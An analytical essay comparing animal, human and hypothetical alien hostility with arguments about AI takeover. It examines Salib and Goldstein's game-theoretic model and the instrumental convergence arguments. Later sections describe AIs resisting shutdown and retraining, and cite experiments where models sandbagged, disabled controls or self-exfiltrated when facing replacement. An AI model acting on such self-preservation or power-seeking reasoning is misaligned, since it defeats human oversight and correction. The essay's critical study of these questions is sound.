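The best natural comparison is between chimpanzees and bonobos. Their ancestors separated roughly one to two million years ago, and nobody has shown that either is much cleverer than the other. In a 2014 paper in *Nature*, Michael Wilson and colleagues counted killings in 18 chimpanzee communities and 4 bonobo communities, some of which researchers had watched for decades. They attributed 152 killings to chimpanzees, 58 of which researchers had seen directly, and a single suspected killing to bonobos. Two-thirds of the chimpanzee killings happened in attacks on other communities, and the attackers typically outnumbered the victim eight to one. The team found that human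 disturbance explained little of the violence, which some anthropologists had blamed on people feeding the animals or destroying their forest. Killing was more common where there were more males and a denser population.

Chimpanzees and bonobos may differ less in everyday aggression. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* compares captive groups and finds that the most aggressive included two groups of bonobos and one of chimpanzees. Zoo apes never meet a hostile neighbouring group, so this comparison provides little evidence about killing between communities. Chimpanzee communities also differ in how often they kill. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that killing has consistently been rare among those in the Taï forest in Ivory Coast, even when their population was denser. These differences all occur among animals of about the same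 intelligence.

The evidence for evolved hostility is stronger within species than between them. From 1998 to 2008 the chimpanzees of Ngogo, in Uganda, killed or probably killed at least 21 members of neighbouring communities, and in 2009 they moved into much of the land where they had attacked. John Mitani and colleagues estimated that their territory grew by 22%. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* reports that the females then had more food and more births, and that more of their infants survived, perhaps partly because there were fewer hostile neighbours left to kill them. This is one community, and other conditions may have changed at the same time, but natural selection could favour hostility towards other chimpanzees if it brings advantages like these.

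### Do cleverer species kill other species more?

Chimpanzees sometimes attack other species the way they attack rival chimpanzees. Southern, Deschner and Pika (2021), in *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas*, report two such attacks on gorillas in Loango National Park, Gabon. Between 2014 and 2018, researchers there saw nine meetings between the two species, all peaceful, and twice the apes fed in the same tree. In February 2019, a party of 27 chimpanzees met five gorillas, surrounded the adult male and beat him until he retreated. They got hold of an infant, which died. In December, 27 chimpanzees met seven gorillas in a tree, and another infant died.

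The researchers consider several explanations. The chimpanzees could have been hunting, but they screamed and barked long before the kill, which hunting chimpanzees avoid, and lost interest soon after it. None of them ate the first infant, though one female ate most of the second. They could have been removing competitors, since both attacks happened when fruit was scarce and the two species were eating much the same food. Or hostility toward other chimpanzees could have spilled over to the gorillas, as one attack took place just after a patrol into neighbouring territory and the other as a patrol seemed to be starting. The human observers may also have frightened off the second group's adult male. Two attacks are too few to show which explanation is right, but the nine peaceful meetings are hard to reconcile with a fixed will to destroy gorillas.

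Carnivores routinely kill carnivores of other species. In a 1999 review in *The American Naturalist*, Palomares and Caro found that such killing accounts for up to 68% of known deaths in some species. The larger animal usually kills the smaller one, as when lions kill cheetah cubs or wolves kill coyotes, and sometimes doesn't eat it. Southern and colleagues note that the killing falls sharply when the two species stop eating the same food, so competition seems to explain more of it than a general dislike of other animals. Such a dislike also wouldn't explain why lions concentrate on cheetahs, leopards and hyenas.

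Bottlenose dolphins are clever animals that sometimes batter harbour porpoises to death and leave the bodies uneaten. Biologists haven't agreed on why, but have suggested competition for fish, practice for killing young dolphins and a kind of play. The baboons in *Confessions of a baboon watcher* caught prey 100 times in 1,000 hours of observation, more than the Gombe chimpanzees did, though few people would call baboons the cleverer species.

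No study appears to settle whether cleverer species kill other species more. A study would need to measure how often each of several hundred species kills others without eating them or defending itself, then compare those rates with a fair measure of intelligence, allowing for body size, diet and shared ancestry. Researchers have fairly good data on brain size but poor data on this kind of killing. The nearest thing to a test is *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, which covers four million years and finds that the region lost carnivores faster as the brains of early humans and their relatives grew. These hominins may have hunted the carnivores' prey, scavenged, or stolen carcasses from them, and the analysis can't separate these possible causes. In each case, the carnivores would have starved because hominins took their food. Many other things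 also changed over the same four million years, which is a common weakness in studies of long trends.

Some of the worst destroyers of other species have little or no intelligence. The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* has no nervous system and no motive to kill. It grows in the skin of frogs and other amphibians, which need their skin to take in water and salts, and infected animals can die of heart failure. Scheele and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2019 that chytrid disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, 90 of which were probably extinct. Other researchers disputed how they reached those numbers, but few doubt that the fungus has destroyed many populations.

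The brown tree snake has an unremarkable brain, yet within about forty years of reaching the Pacific island of Guam it had wiped out most of the native forest bird species, simply by feeding on them. It arrived around the end of the Second World War, probably in military cargo, and Guam's birds had evolved with no predator like it.

People helped spread the chytrid fungus by trading infected amphibians around the world, and they brought the brown tree snake to Guam. Both introductions led to extinctions, without anyone needing to foresee or want them.

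### Mammoths, sloths and Neanderthals

About 50,000 years ago, some 150 genera of mammals heavier than 44 kilograms were spread across every continent except Antarctica. By 10,000 years ago at least 97 of them were gone, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and the marsupial lion, according to a 2004 review by Barnosky and colleagues. Researchers have debated for decades whether people or the changing climate killed them.

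The argument that people caused large animals to go extinct rests largely on when and where the extinctions happened. Losses were heaviest in Australia and the Americas, where people arrived late and the animals had never met human hunters, and lightest in Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside people. Many of the lost species had survived similar climate changes at the end of earlier ice ages. The climate warmed on both the American mainland and the Caribbean islands, but ground sloths survived thousands of years longer on the islands and disappeared after people arrived there.

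Those who blame the climate reply that people left little evidence of killing the animals. North America lost more than thirty genera, but Grayson and Meltzer have accepted fewer than twenty sites there as places where people killed or butchered any of them. Stewart and colleagues (2021) found that the size of North America's large animal populations followed changes in temperature, not human population growth. Barnosky and colleagues thought that both climate and people had contributed in the northern hemisphere. In a 2024 review, Svenning and colleagues attribute most of the worldwide pattern of extinctions to people.

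Whoever is right, the hunters could have caused extinctions without meaning to. Large mammals breed slowly, so a population can collapse when hunters kill only slightly more each year than are born. In 2001, John Alroy simulated hunters spreading through North America, and his model correctly predicted the survival or extinction of 32 of 41 species. It produced mass extinction even when the simulated hunters killed at random and made little effort. A band that killed one mammoth in a good year could not have known that the species was dying out.

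Neanderthals are a closer test, because they were another intelligent human species. They had brains as large as ours and disappeared around 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans spread through Europe. One common explanation is that our ancestors were cleverer and killed or outcompeted them. *Neandertal Demise* reviews the archaeology behind such claims and finds no support for the idea that Neanderthals hunted less well. They hunted large game and also ate birds, rabbits, seafood and plants.

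There is little direct evidence that modern humans killed Neanderthals. A Neanderthal from Shanidar cave in Iraq had a rib wound that may have come from a light spear of the kind modern humans threw, but other weapons could have caused it. The evidence that the two groups interbred is much stronger, since people whose ancestors lived outside Africa have roughly 1% to 2% Neanderthal DNA. The DNA doesn't show whether the encounters were friendly, but some of the children lived, and their communities raised them. Vaesen and colleagues showed in 2019 that the Neanderthal population may have been so small that inbreeding and chance could have caused its extinction even without modern humans. Modern humans outlived the Neanderthals, but nobody can show that they set out to destroy them.

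### Overuse, by-product and deliberate extermination

For the last few centuries there are written records, and they show people ending species in three ways.

- **Overuse.** People kill the animals because they want something from them. Russian fur hunters ate Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, to extinction by about 1768, 27 years after Europeans first described it. They had every reason to want more sea cows.
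- **By-product harm.** People clear a forest, drain a marsh or let rats off a ship, and a species loses its food or meets a new predator.
- **Deliberate extermination.** People want the species gone.

Most recorded extinctions seem to have been by-products of human activity. In its 2023 assessment of invasive species, IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity, found that they had played a part in 60% of recorded extinctions and had been the only cause of 16%. Saban and Wiens (2025) studied 912 plant and animal species that had died out over 500 years. They found that invasive species were the main cause on islands, while habitat loss mattered more on continents, where many of the extinct species lived in fresh water. In several groups, extinctions peaked about a century ago and have since slowed. Some of this slowing may not be real, because biologists often wait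 decades before they declare a species extinct. Overuse of wildlife remains a serious threat to surviving species, particularly in the sea.

Deliberate extermination of an animal species is rare by comparison, but it has happened. Tasmanian sheep farmers blamed the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator the size of a dog, for their losses. Between 1888 and 1909 the colonial and then state government paid bounties on more than 2,000 thylacines. The last known one died in Hobart Zoo in 1936, two months after the government gave the species legal protection. Disease, habitat loss and hunting by dogs may have contributed to the extinction.

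The bounty payers wanted thylacines killed as a means of protecting their sheep, and the government would hardly have spent the money if the animals had eaten only wallabies. They probably overestimated the danger to sheep, and so helped to destroy a species that posed less of a threat than they believed. Attard and colleagues modelled the thylacine's skull in 2011 and concluded that its jaws suited much smaller prey than an adult sheep.

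The smallpox virus is the clearest case of people succeeding in deliberately wiping something out. It killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century, and in 1980 the World Health Organization announced that vaccination had eradicated it. But one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia still keep samples, and governments have repeatedly put off destroying them because the samples might be useful for research. It is doubtful whether viruses are alive, so smallpox is weak evidence about how people treat animals.

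Geneticists may soon be able to exterminate insects in the wild. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so that nearly all the offspring inherit it. If it also makes females infertile, it spreads even as it shrinks the population. In 2018 Kyrou and colleagues tested such a drive on caged mosquitoes of a species that carries malaria, and the mosquitoes died out after 7 to 11 generations.

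In *Science* in 2025, Kaebnick and colleagues discussed whether people should deliberately make a species extinct in the wild. They considered malaria mosquitoes, rodents that destroy island wildlife, and the New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living animals. They concluded that deliberate extinction could be acceptable, but only in extremely rare cases. Those in the debate who would accept extinction want to prevent suffering and disease, not to kill the animals for its own sake. Others think that a species has value even when it does terrible harm.

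### Conservation

Humans spend money to keep other species alive, which they would not do if intelligence itself made beings want to destroy them. These efforts sometimes work. Bolam and colleagues estimated in 2020 that conservation had prevented between 28 and 48 extinctions of birds and mammals since 1993. By 1982 only 22 California condors were left. Although condors have no great economic value, biologists caught every wild one and bred them in zoos, and the birds now fly over California and Arizona again.

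A real case resembles the dam and the fish. In the 1970s the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government company, had nearly finished a dam on the Little Tennessee River when biologists discovered a small fish there, the snail darter. Nobody was trying to kill the fish, but the dam threatened it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the Endangered Species Act forbade the company to close the dam's gates. Congress then exempted the dam, and the company closed the gates in 1979. Biologists had already moved some of the fish to other rivers, where they survived, and in 2022 the government took the snail darter off its list of threatened species. In 2025 researchers argued that it had always been a population of another darter, not a separate species.

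Conservation history most strongly suggests that people's goals can change quickly without a change in their intelligence. Tasmania was still paying people to kill thylacines in 1909, and it made killing them illegal in 1936. Evolution cannot have altered human intelligence in 27 years, but farmers, scientists and voters came to value different things.

Conservation is still little comfort to anyone who fears being the weaker species, because obscure species get little of it and it usually starts after the damage is done. Bar-On and colleagues (2018) estimated that wild mammals make up only about 4% of the mass of mammals on Earth, and that humans and their livestock make up the rest. Hardly anyone hates wild mammals, but we have confined them to the gaps between our farms because we wanted the land.

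### When one human society conquers another

People who fear a stronger newcomer, such as aliens or an AI, often point to colonial conquest, as Hawking did when he compared the arrival of aliens to Columbus's arrival in the Americas. Koch and colleagues (2019) estimate that about 60 million people lived there in 1492 and that 90% of them had died by 1600, though other scholars' estimates of the 1492 population are much lower.

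The conquerors' motives were mixed. Disease caused most of the deaths, and the Spanish usually regretted losing workers, if not the loss of life. Where colonists wanted to farm the land themselves, the inhabitants were in the way. The historian Patrick Wolfe argued in 2006 that the primary motive for eliminating native peoples in such colonies was access to territory, not race. On this view, elimination was a means of getting land.

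Hatred could also lead people to kill against their own interests. In 1904 the German general Lothar von Trotha ordered his troops to shoot every Herero man they found within the borders of German South West Africa, now Namibia, and to drive out the women and children. Theodor Leutwein, the colony's governor, had opposed destroying the Herero because the colony needed them as herders and labourers, but von Trotha persisted. The desire for land and labour therefore does not explain every massacre.

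Chimpanzees attack when they outnumber the victim by eight to one, and human armies have also been most willing to attack people who could not fight back. For four centuries Europeans mostly traded from the coast of West Africa, because malaria and strong African states kept them out of the interior. They conquered the region only after quinine and better guns had made conquest less dangerous. The analogy with conquest therefore supports the fear that a much stronger newcomer with a use for our land or resources could do us great harm, and that our safety would depend heavily on what it wanted.

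The history of human conquest doesn't support the idea that a newcomer such as AI would harm us because it was more intelligent. The conquerors were not more intelligent than the people they conquered. They had guns, ships and diseases, and often local allies, as Hernán Cortés did when tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans joined his attack on the Aztec capital. In 1835 about 900 Māori from two tribes, some of them armed with guns, invaded the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand. The Moriori who lived there descended from the same Polynesian settlers as the Māori, and they kept to their long-standing law against killing. The invaders killed some 300 of them and enslaved the rest, and by the 1860s only about 100 were left. The two peoples had shared ancestors only a few centuries earlier, so neither intelligence nor a different evolutionary history can explain why one attacked the other.

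Conquerors and conquered were also both human. They needed the same farmland, water and food, and shared whatever hostility toward rival groups humans have inherited. A newcomer with other needs might want nothing we have, but it might also lack the sense of kinship that sometimes restrained the conquerors. The Spanish friar Bartolomé de las Casas, for example, could spend decades campaigning for the peoples of the Americas because he recognised them as people like himself.

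## Attack out of fear: alien civilisations, the security dilemma and AI

The attackers in the last section mostly wanted something, such as land, food or the death of a rival. People can also attack only because they are afraid that the other side will attack them. Scientists and novelists have explored this possibility for alien civilisations, whose intentions nobody can know, and a law professor and a philosopher have recently applied similar reasoning to AI.

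### The dispute over alien contact

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman argued that any aliens able to spread through the galaxy would probably be peaceful. They reasoned that a society advanced enough to travel between stars must first have invented weapons that could destroy it. Violent societies would use those weapons on themselves before they could spread far, so only societies that had learned to control their aggression would last.

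The argument shows at most that the survivors can coexist with opponents who could destroy them in return. They might treat a weaker species differently. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war with each other for forty years while both fought long wars in much weaker countries. A civilisation could also survive its own weapons because one faction had conquered all the others.

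Hawking expected contact with aliens to go badly. In a 2010 television series, he compared it to Columbus's arrival, which "didn't turn out very well for the Native Americans" (AP, 2010). Khan (2010), in *Scientists weigh in on Stephen Hawking's alien warning*, reports that Hawking imagined nomads who had stripped their own planet and travelled from one refuelling stop to the next. They would harm us to get resources, without malice or fear.

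Hawking said that we only have to look at ourselves to see how intelligent life might become something we wouldn't want to meet, according to Ambroise (2012) in *Say no to aliens*. But aliens might not need what human conquerors wanted. Sagan and the astronomer Iosif Shklovskii suggested that a society able to cross interstellar space should already have machines to do its work and ways to make its own food, so it would have little reason to eat or enslave us, according to Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*

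*The Enigma of Contact* (Centauri Dreams, 2010) noted that people widely assume contact would be either devastating or benign. Baum and colleagues thought many such predictions came from the hopes and fears of the people who made them, so they listed as many outcomes as they could. Aliens might teach us science, ignore us, or turn up as refugees who need looking after. They might also attack us, infect us with a disease or crush us by accident. Baum and colleagues warn that the many harmful outcomes on their list don't make harm likely, and they don't estimate probabilities. They also cite surveys in which many people around the world expected contact to benefit humanity, so people do not always expect the worst of an unknown mind.

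In one of their scenarios, the aliens care about all civilisations equally but destroy ours anyway. They notice that humans are expanding fast and wiping out other species, perhaps because greenhouse gases have changed the light that reaches them from Earth. They fear that we will eventually do the same to other civilisations, and they strike early because we will be harder to destroy later. They could be wrong about the danger, as the Tasmanian farmers were about the thylacine, and kill us because of a mistaken forecast without being hostile to us.

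### The dark forest

In *The Dark Forest* (2008), by the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin, fear is the normal condition of the universe. The novel offers an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens if the galaxy has had so much time and space to produce them. One of its characters reasons as follows.

1. Survival is a civilisation's primary need.
2. Civilisations keep expanding, but the amount of matter in the universe stays the same.
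3. No civilisation can be sure that another is harmless, or that the other believes it to be harmless, and so on without end. Liu calls this the chain of suspicion.
4. A weak civilisation can quickly become a strong one, through what Liu calls a technological explosion.
5. Anyone who discovers another civilisation should therefore destroy it, and everyone should hide.

Most civilisations plausibly want to survive, but Liu's argument requires them to value survival so far above everything else that a small reduction in danger justifies killing billions of strangers. Humans do not behave as though survival matters that much to them. Governments have kept nuclear weapons for eighty years, although the weapons endanger everyone, and astronomers have deliberately sent messages to the stars.

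A civilisation cannot keep growing by a steady percentage for long. If it started with one kilogram of matter and used 1% more each year, it would need more than the mass of the Milky Way within 10,000 years. Baum and colleagues argue that if such growth were possible across the galaxy, we would probably have noticed it. They expect surviving civilisations to have learned to use resources sustainably, although one that spread as fast as it sustainably could might still consume Earth. On this view, some unknown civilisations would be dangerous to us, but Liu's argument requires all of them to be potential rivals for matter.

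The chain of suspicion is more convincing. If two civilisations lived 50 light years apart, a question and its answer would take 100 years, so neither side could clear up a misunderstanding quickly. Baum and colleagues point out that the same delay would make a war hard to organise. Being unsure about a stranger is a reason to attack only if the stranger is dangerous enough and attacking makes you safer.

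Human history supports the idea of a technological explosion, since people went from the first radio signals to the first satellite in about sixty years. But rapid progress also makes an attack less reliable. During a weapon's 500-year journey, its target may settle other planets and learn to trace the weapon to its source.

Liu's conclusion therefore also depends on the premise that an attack takes few resources, is certain to succeed and is hard for anyone else to see. An attack that fails turns a possible enemy into a real one, and a visible attack reveals the attacker's position. Hiding may also be impossible. Earth has leaked radio signals for about a century, and the oxygen in its atmosphere has been a possible sign of life for about two billion years, so a hunter nearby would have had plenty of time to find us.

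Our failure to detect alien civilisations also does little to support Liu's argument, because intelligent life may be rare or too far away. His premises make a dark forest possible but do not prove that we live in one.

### The fear of being attacked first

Liu's chain of suspicion resembles an idea that the economist Thomas Schelling described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks that *he* is about to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He worried that a frightened government might start a nuclear war because it believed its equally frightened enemy was about to.

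In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed a slower process, the security dilemma. A country buys weapons to protect itself, which makes its neighbours less safe, so they buy weapons too. Jervis argued that the danger depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether countries can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Forts cannot be used to invade, but tanks can be used for either defence or invasion. The danger is greatest when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell what the weapons are for. The danger also depends on what people believe. In 1914 many European generals thought that attackers had the advantage, but trench warfare favoured defenders.

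A small example shows how fear can cause an attack that neither side wants. Two sides must each decide, once and without talking, whether to hold back or strike. The table shows what one side gets, and the other side faces the same choices and results.

| | The other side holds back | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **You strike** | 2 | 1 |

Both sides like peace best. Striking a side that holds back brings only 2, less than leaving it alone, so neither side values destruction. The only reason to strike is to avoid getting 0.

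Let q be the chance you give to the other side holding back. If you hold back, you get 3 with chance q and 0 otherwise, an average of 3q. If you strike, you get 2 with chance q and 1 otherwise, an average of 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better when 3q is more than 1 + q, that is, when q is more than 1/2.

Now suppose a new weapon raises the gain from striking first to 2.5. Striking then averages 2.5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 1.5q, so holding back is better only if q is more than 2/3. A side that thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will hold back would have held back before. Now it strikes, because striking averages 1.9 and holding back 1.8. It still likes peace best, and its opinion of the other side hasn't changed. If it realises that the other side has done the same calculation, it has even more reason to strike.

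Greater harm from a surprise attack has a similar effect. If you still gain 2 by striking first but lose 3 when you are struck while holding back, holding back is the better choice only when q is more than 4/5.

The chance q is only a guess about another mind. Two peaceful civilisations that knew nothing about each other might both guess too low, perhaps because their stories were full of invaders, and both would attack. Each would then believe it had been right about the other's hostility. Distrust between two armed sides can produce the hostility they expect, whereas the angler's distrust of the dam company didn't make the company any more hostile.

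The example exaggerates the danger in one respect, because real opponents can usually talk, wait and inspect each other's weapons, all of which can raise q. They can also reduce the gain from striking first, which is partly why nuclear powers put missiles on submarines that could strike back after a surprise attack.

### Salib and Goldstein's model of humans and AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They consider moderately powerful AIs that have goals in conflict with ours and can predict what people will do. People could not reliably control such AIs, but the AIs could not be sure of defeating humanity either.

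Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. The owner may switch it off, retrain it or delete it, and often has good reason to. For example, a system that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%. But the AI can't achieve its goals once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as their own survival. The AI would also expect governments to take the owner's side, so it would have a reason to disable humanity as a whole. The owner would get most of the benefit of shutting the AI down, but everyone would share the risk of it fighting back.

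Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. They count shutting an AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it as attacks by humans. If both sides ignore each other, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

In this game, attacking is better whatever the other side does, because 5,000 is more than 3,000 and 1,000 is more than 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides attack, although both would be better off if neither did. Trust doesn't help, since a side that was certain the other would hold back would still gain by attacking. Each side wants resources that the other would use up, and neither acts out of hatred.

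The result depends heavily on the figure of 5,000. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought 2,000 instead, the game would be the example above with every number multiplied by 1,000, and enough trust would keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape, and they assume that attackers have the advantage. Nobody has measured that advantage for a conflict between humans and AI.

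AIs would also have less reason than aliens to be unsure about humans, though humans would still face an unfamiliar mind. Companies publicly retire their older models, so an AI that expected its owner to switch it off would often be right.

### Rights as a way out

Salib and Goldstein first ask whether the law could calm AIs by giving them a right not to be deleted. An AI would then have less to lose by obeying its owner. But people give something up by protecting AIs this way, so they may be tempted to withdraw the right later, and AIs may expect them to. If AIs are getting stronger every year, people may also prefer to attack while they still can, which is the same worry as Liu's fear of a technological explosion.

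The protection may not work even if everyone trusts it. In the model, obeying must bring the AI more than the 1,000 it would get from fighting, and people must still keep more than the 3,000 they would get from leaving it alone. People can give up enough to meet both conditions if a successful attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, much as companies can. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to enforce it, but courts could enforce small bargains. For example, people might give an AI some computing power for its own projects in return for a new vaccine.

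In the model, each such bargain gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 of them each has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. An AI that owned property would also have something to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter it from breaking the law.

Salib and Goldstein point to evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between them today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But trade does not always prevent war. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

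### Objections to the proposal

Trade makes peace possible in this model but doesn't guarantee it. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of 0. The rights therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game like the earlier example, in which peace depends on trust. If all the future trade is worth V to each side, holding back is the better choice only when q is more than 1,000/(V − 4,000). If V is 5,001, so that trade is worth barely more than a successful attack, each side must be 99.9% sure that the other will hold back. If V is 10,000, a chance of more than one in six is enough. The proposal needs trade to be worth far more than conquest, particularly if the two sides have little reason to trust each other.

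The total of 5,001 also assumes that a benefit in the distant future counts as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that counting later benefits for less would generally just mean that more trades were necessary. If the reduction is large enough, though, no number of trades would be enough. If each trade counted for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth no more than 3,000. Larger or more frequent trades would reduce this problem.

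The proposal would also fail if people had nothing that AIs wanted, as Salib and Goldstein accept. They reply that human work might stay useful for a long time because of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because she can spend the time on surgery. Similarly, an AI that did every job better than people might leave some jobs to them. But comparative advantage shows only that trading with people can be better than having no dealings with them, not that it is better than taking their land and electricity to run more AIs.

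Another worry is that AIs could use their rights to gather wealth and power, and so become more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein think this is less likely than it seems, because an AI that earned a lot from peaceful trade would have more reason to keep trading. But this argument holds only until AIs are strong enough to take everything at little risk, and the rights might help them reach that point sooner.

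Rights may also be the wrong place to start, because governments could instead forbid companies to build such AIs until researchers know how to make them safe. Salib and Goldstein say this might be wise if it were feasible, but they expect political obstacles and international competition to get in the way. They propose rights mainly for a world in which companies have built dangerous AIs anyway.

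### Does the model need AIs with lasting goals?

Salib and Goldstein assume only that AIs have goals, not that they are conscious or evil or that they hate humans. For the model to work, though, at least some of these goals must last.

A chatbot whose only goal was to answer the current question would lose nothing if its owner deleted it afterwards, so it would have no reason to attack anyone. It would also gain nothing from 1,667 trades. An AI that had to finish a task by Friday might resist a shutdown before then, but would have no reason to resist one afterwards. Only an AI whose goals extended into next year would have much to fear from its owner or much to gain from a long peace.

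The model also treats all AIs as a single player. Salib and Goldstein defend this by suggesting that millions of copies of one system might have identical goals and work together. But if each copy cared only about its own task, there would be no united opponent to fear, and a bargain with one copy would not bind the rest.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that current systems are only beginning to pursue goals over time, and can carry out plans only for tasks that take people less than a day. They expect this to change because AI companies are trying to build systems that can work on their own for longer. They also cite experiments as evidence that AIs already resist having their goals changed. In these experiments, researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them, and some of the models made deliberate mistakes or tried to disable the controls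 on them or copy themselves elsewhere.

But Salib and Goldstein themselves describe the models in one of these studies as serving "in-context objectives", goals that apply within the test. The study shows that a system can resist replacement for the sake of a goal it has at the moment, but not that it would carry that goal into its next task. A system that didn't keep its goals between tasks would have little reason to value years of peaceful trade.

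## From a will to dominate to reasons for taking control, 2008 to 2026

In Salib and Goldstein's model, AIs resist their owners because they cannot achieve their goals once they are switched off. This reasoning took its modern form in 2008, and since then the main argument that AI could be dangerous has not depended on malice. Its critics mostly agree that machines need not have an inborn wish to rule. They disagree about whether machines would have other reasons to take control, and whether those reasons would be strong enough to make them harm people.

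### The argument without malice

The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro began *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with a robot whose makers want it only to play chess. Unless they take special precautions, he argued, it will break into other machines to copy itself, gather resources without regard for anyone's safety, and resist anyone who tries to turn it off. It will do these things only because it can win more games if it keeps running, has more computing power, and keeps chess as its goal.

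Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" because he expected them in any advanced system whose designers did not counteract them. They are instrumental goals, though, so unlike a robot with an animal's fear of death, Omohundro's robot should let its makers replace it with a stronger player, as long as the new one also wanted to win at chess.

In the same year Yudkowsky wrote, in an essay on AI and global risk, that an AI would neither hate nor love you, but that you are made of atoms it could use for something else. On this view, an AI would destroy people as a means to another goal. Taken literally, the need for atoms is a weak motive, because all the people alive weigh about 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, and a machine that needed matter could find nearly all of it elsewhere. People would get in its way mainly because they use land, water and electricity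 and might switch it off.

In 2012 Bostrom combined two claims, one of which was the orthogonality thesis. It gives people a reason not to assume that an intelligent machine will be kind. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) compares the thesis with the philosopher David Hume's view that reason is the slave of the passions, and concludes that good goals will not emerge by themselves as a system gets smarter.

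Salib and Goldstein rely on Bostrom's other claim, instrumental convergence. He argued that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain means because those means help with a wide range of final goals. His best-known example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible.

- **Survival.** A machine that no longer exists makes no paperclips.
- **Keeping its final goal.** If someone changed the machine so that it wanted fewer paperclips, there would probably be fewer. It therefore has a reason to prevent the change, judged by the goal it has now.
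- **Better thinking and better technology.** Both would help it to find cheaper ways of making paperclips.
- **Resources.** More metal and energy mean more paperclips.

*Institutional AI* (2026) takes this argument further, arguing that even an agent that only calculated the digits of pi would have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate potential threats. This agent could always use another computer because pi has infinitely many digits, but that reasoning wouldn't apply to an agent that needed only the first thousand.

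There are also exceptions when several agents deal with each other. According to the 2018 review, an agent might want to change its goals so that it always honoured contracts, because others would then trust it. This would help with the problem in Salib and Goldstein's model, where each side fears that the other will break the peace.

### Alpha males, elephants and a flooded town

Pinker thinks that stories about AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. "Being smart," he writes, "is not the same as wanting something." He argues that human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because it evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. That history shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one primate species, and despots and serial killers are among its products. In his view, people who infer that AI will treat us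 as we have treated animals mistake a feature of our species for a feature of intelligence.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, took a similar view in "Don't Fear the Terminator", the Scientific American article that compares intelligence to horns. They suggest that people associate intelligence with dominance because cleverness helped our primate ancestors gain rank and have more children. If we had descended from elephants, we might associate it with cooperation, because female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies. Male elephants do fight for dominance, since only the strongest get to mate, but they are not cleverer than the females. Zador and LeCun conclude that the wish to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They also argue that AI never needed a survival instinct because it did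 not have to evolve.

This is a good reply to the claim of inherent hostility, and it fits what field researchers have found about chimpanzees and bonobos. But it does not answer Omohundro, because his argument about a chess robot does not depend on testosterone.

Pinker also discusses the newer argument, with the example of an AI that is assigned to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level and floods a town because nobody told it to care about the people there. He finds such stories self-refuting because they require an AI brilliant enough to rewire human brains yet too stupid to understand what its makers meant. In his view, intelligence includes the ability to satisfy conflicting goals and to interpret what a speaker intends.

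But an AI could do this kind of harm without misunderstanding anyone. A tax adviser who finds a loophole usually understands what the legislators wanted and uses the loophole anyway. Similarly, an AI could know what its makers meant by "keep the water level steady" and still aim only at the water level. Pinker is right that a cleverer machine would make fewer blunders, but whether it would care about what its makers meant depends on how they trained it.

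Pinker puts more weight on the habits of the people who build machines. Over the twentieth century, he writes, death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents fell by more than 95%, because governments and engineers used accident statistics to make technology safer. This is evidence that people don't usually hand power to untested machines. But engineers learned much of this from past accidents, and the method works only if each accident is small enough for people to survive and correct. He also relied on AI being narrow. In 2019 he described each system as an idiot savant that could not leap to problems it was not built for. That is no longer true of language models.

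### The coffee robot

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and an argument followed in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves it. A commenter called Elliot Olds began by writing that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown and seek power because both would help it make money.

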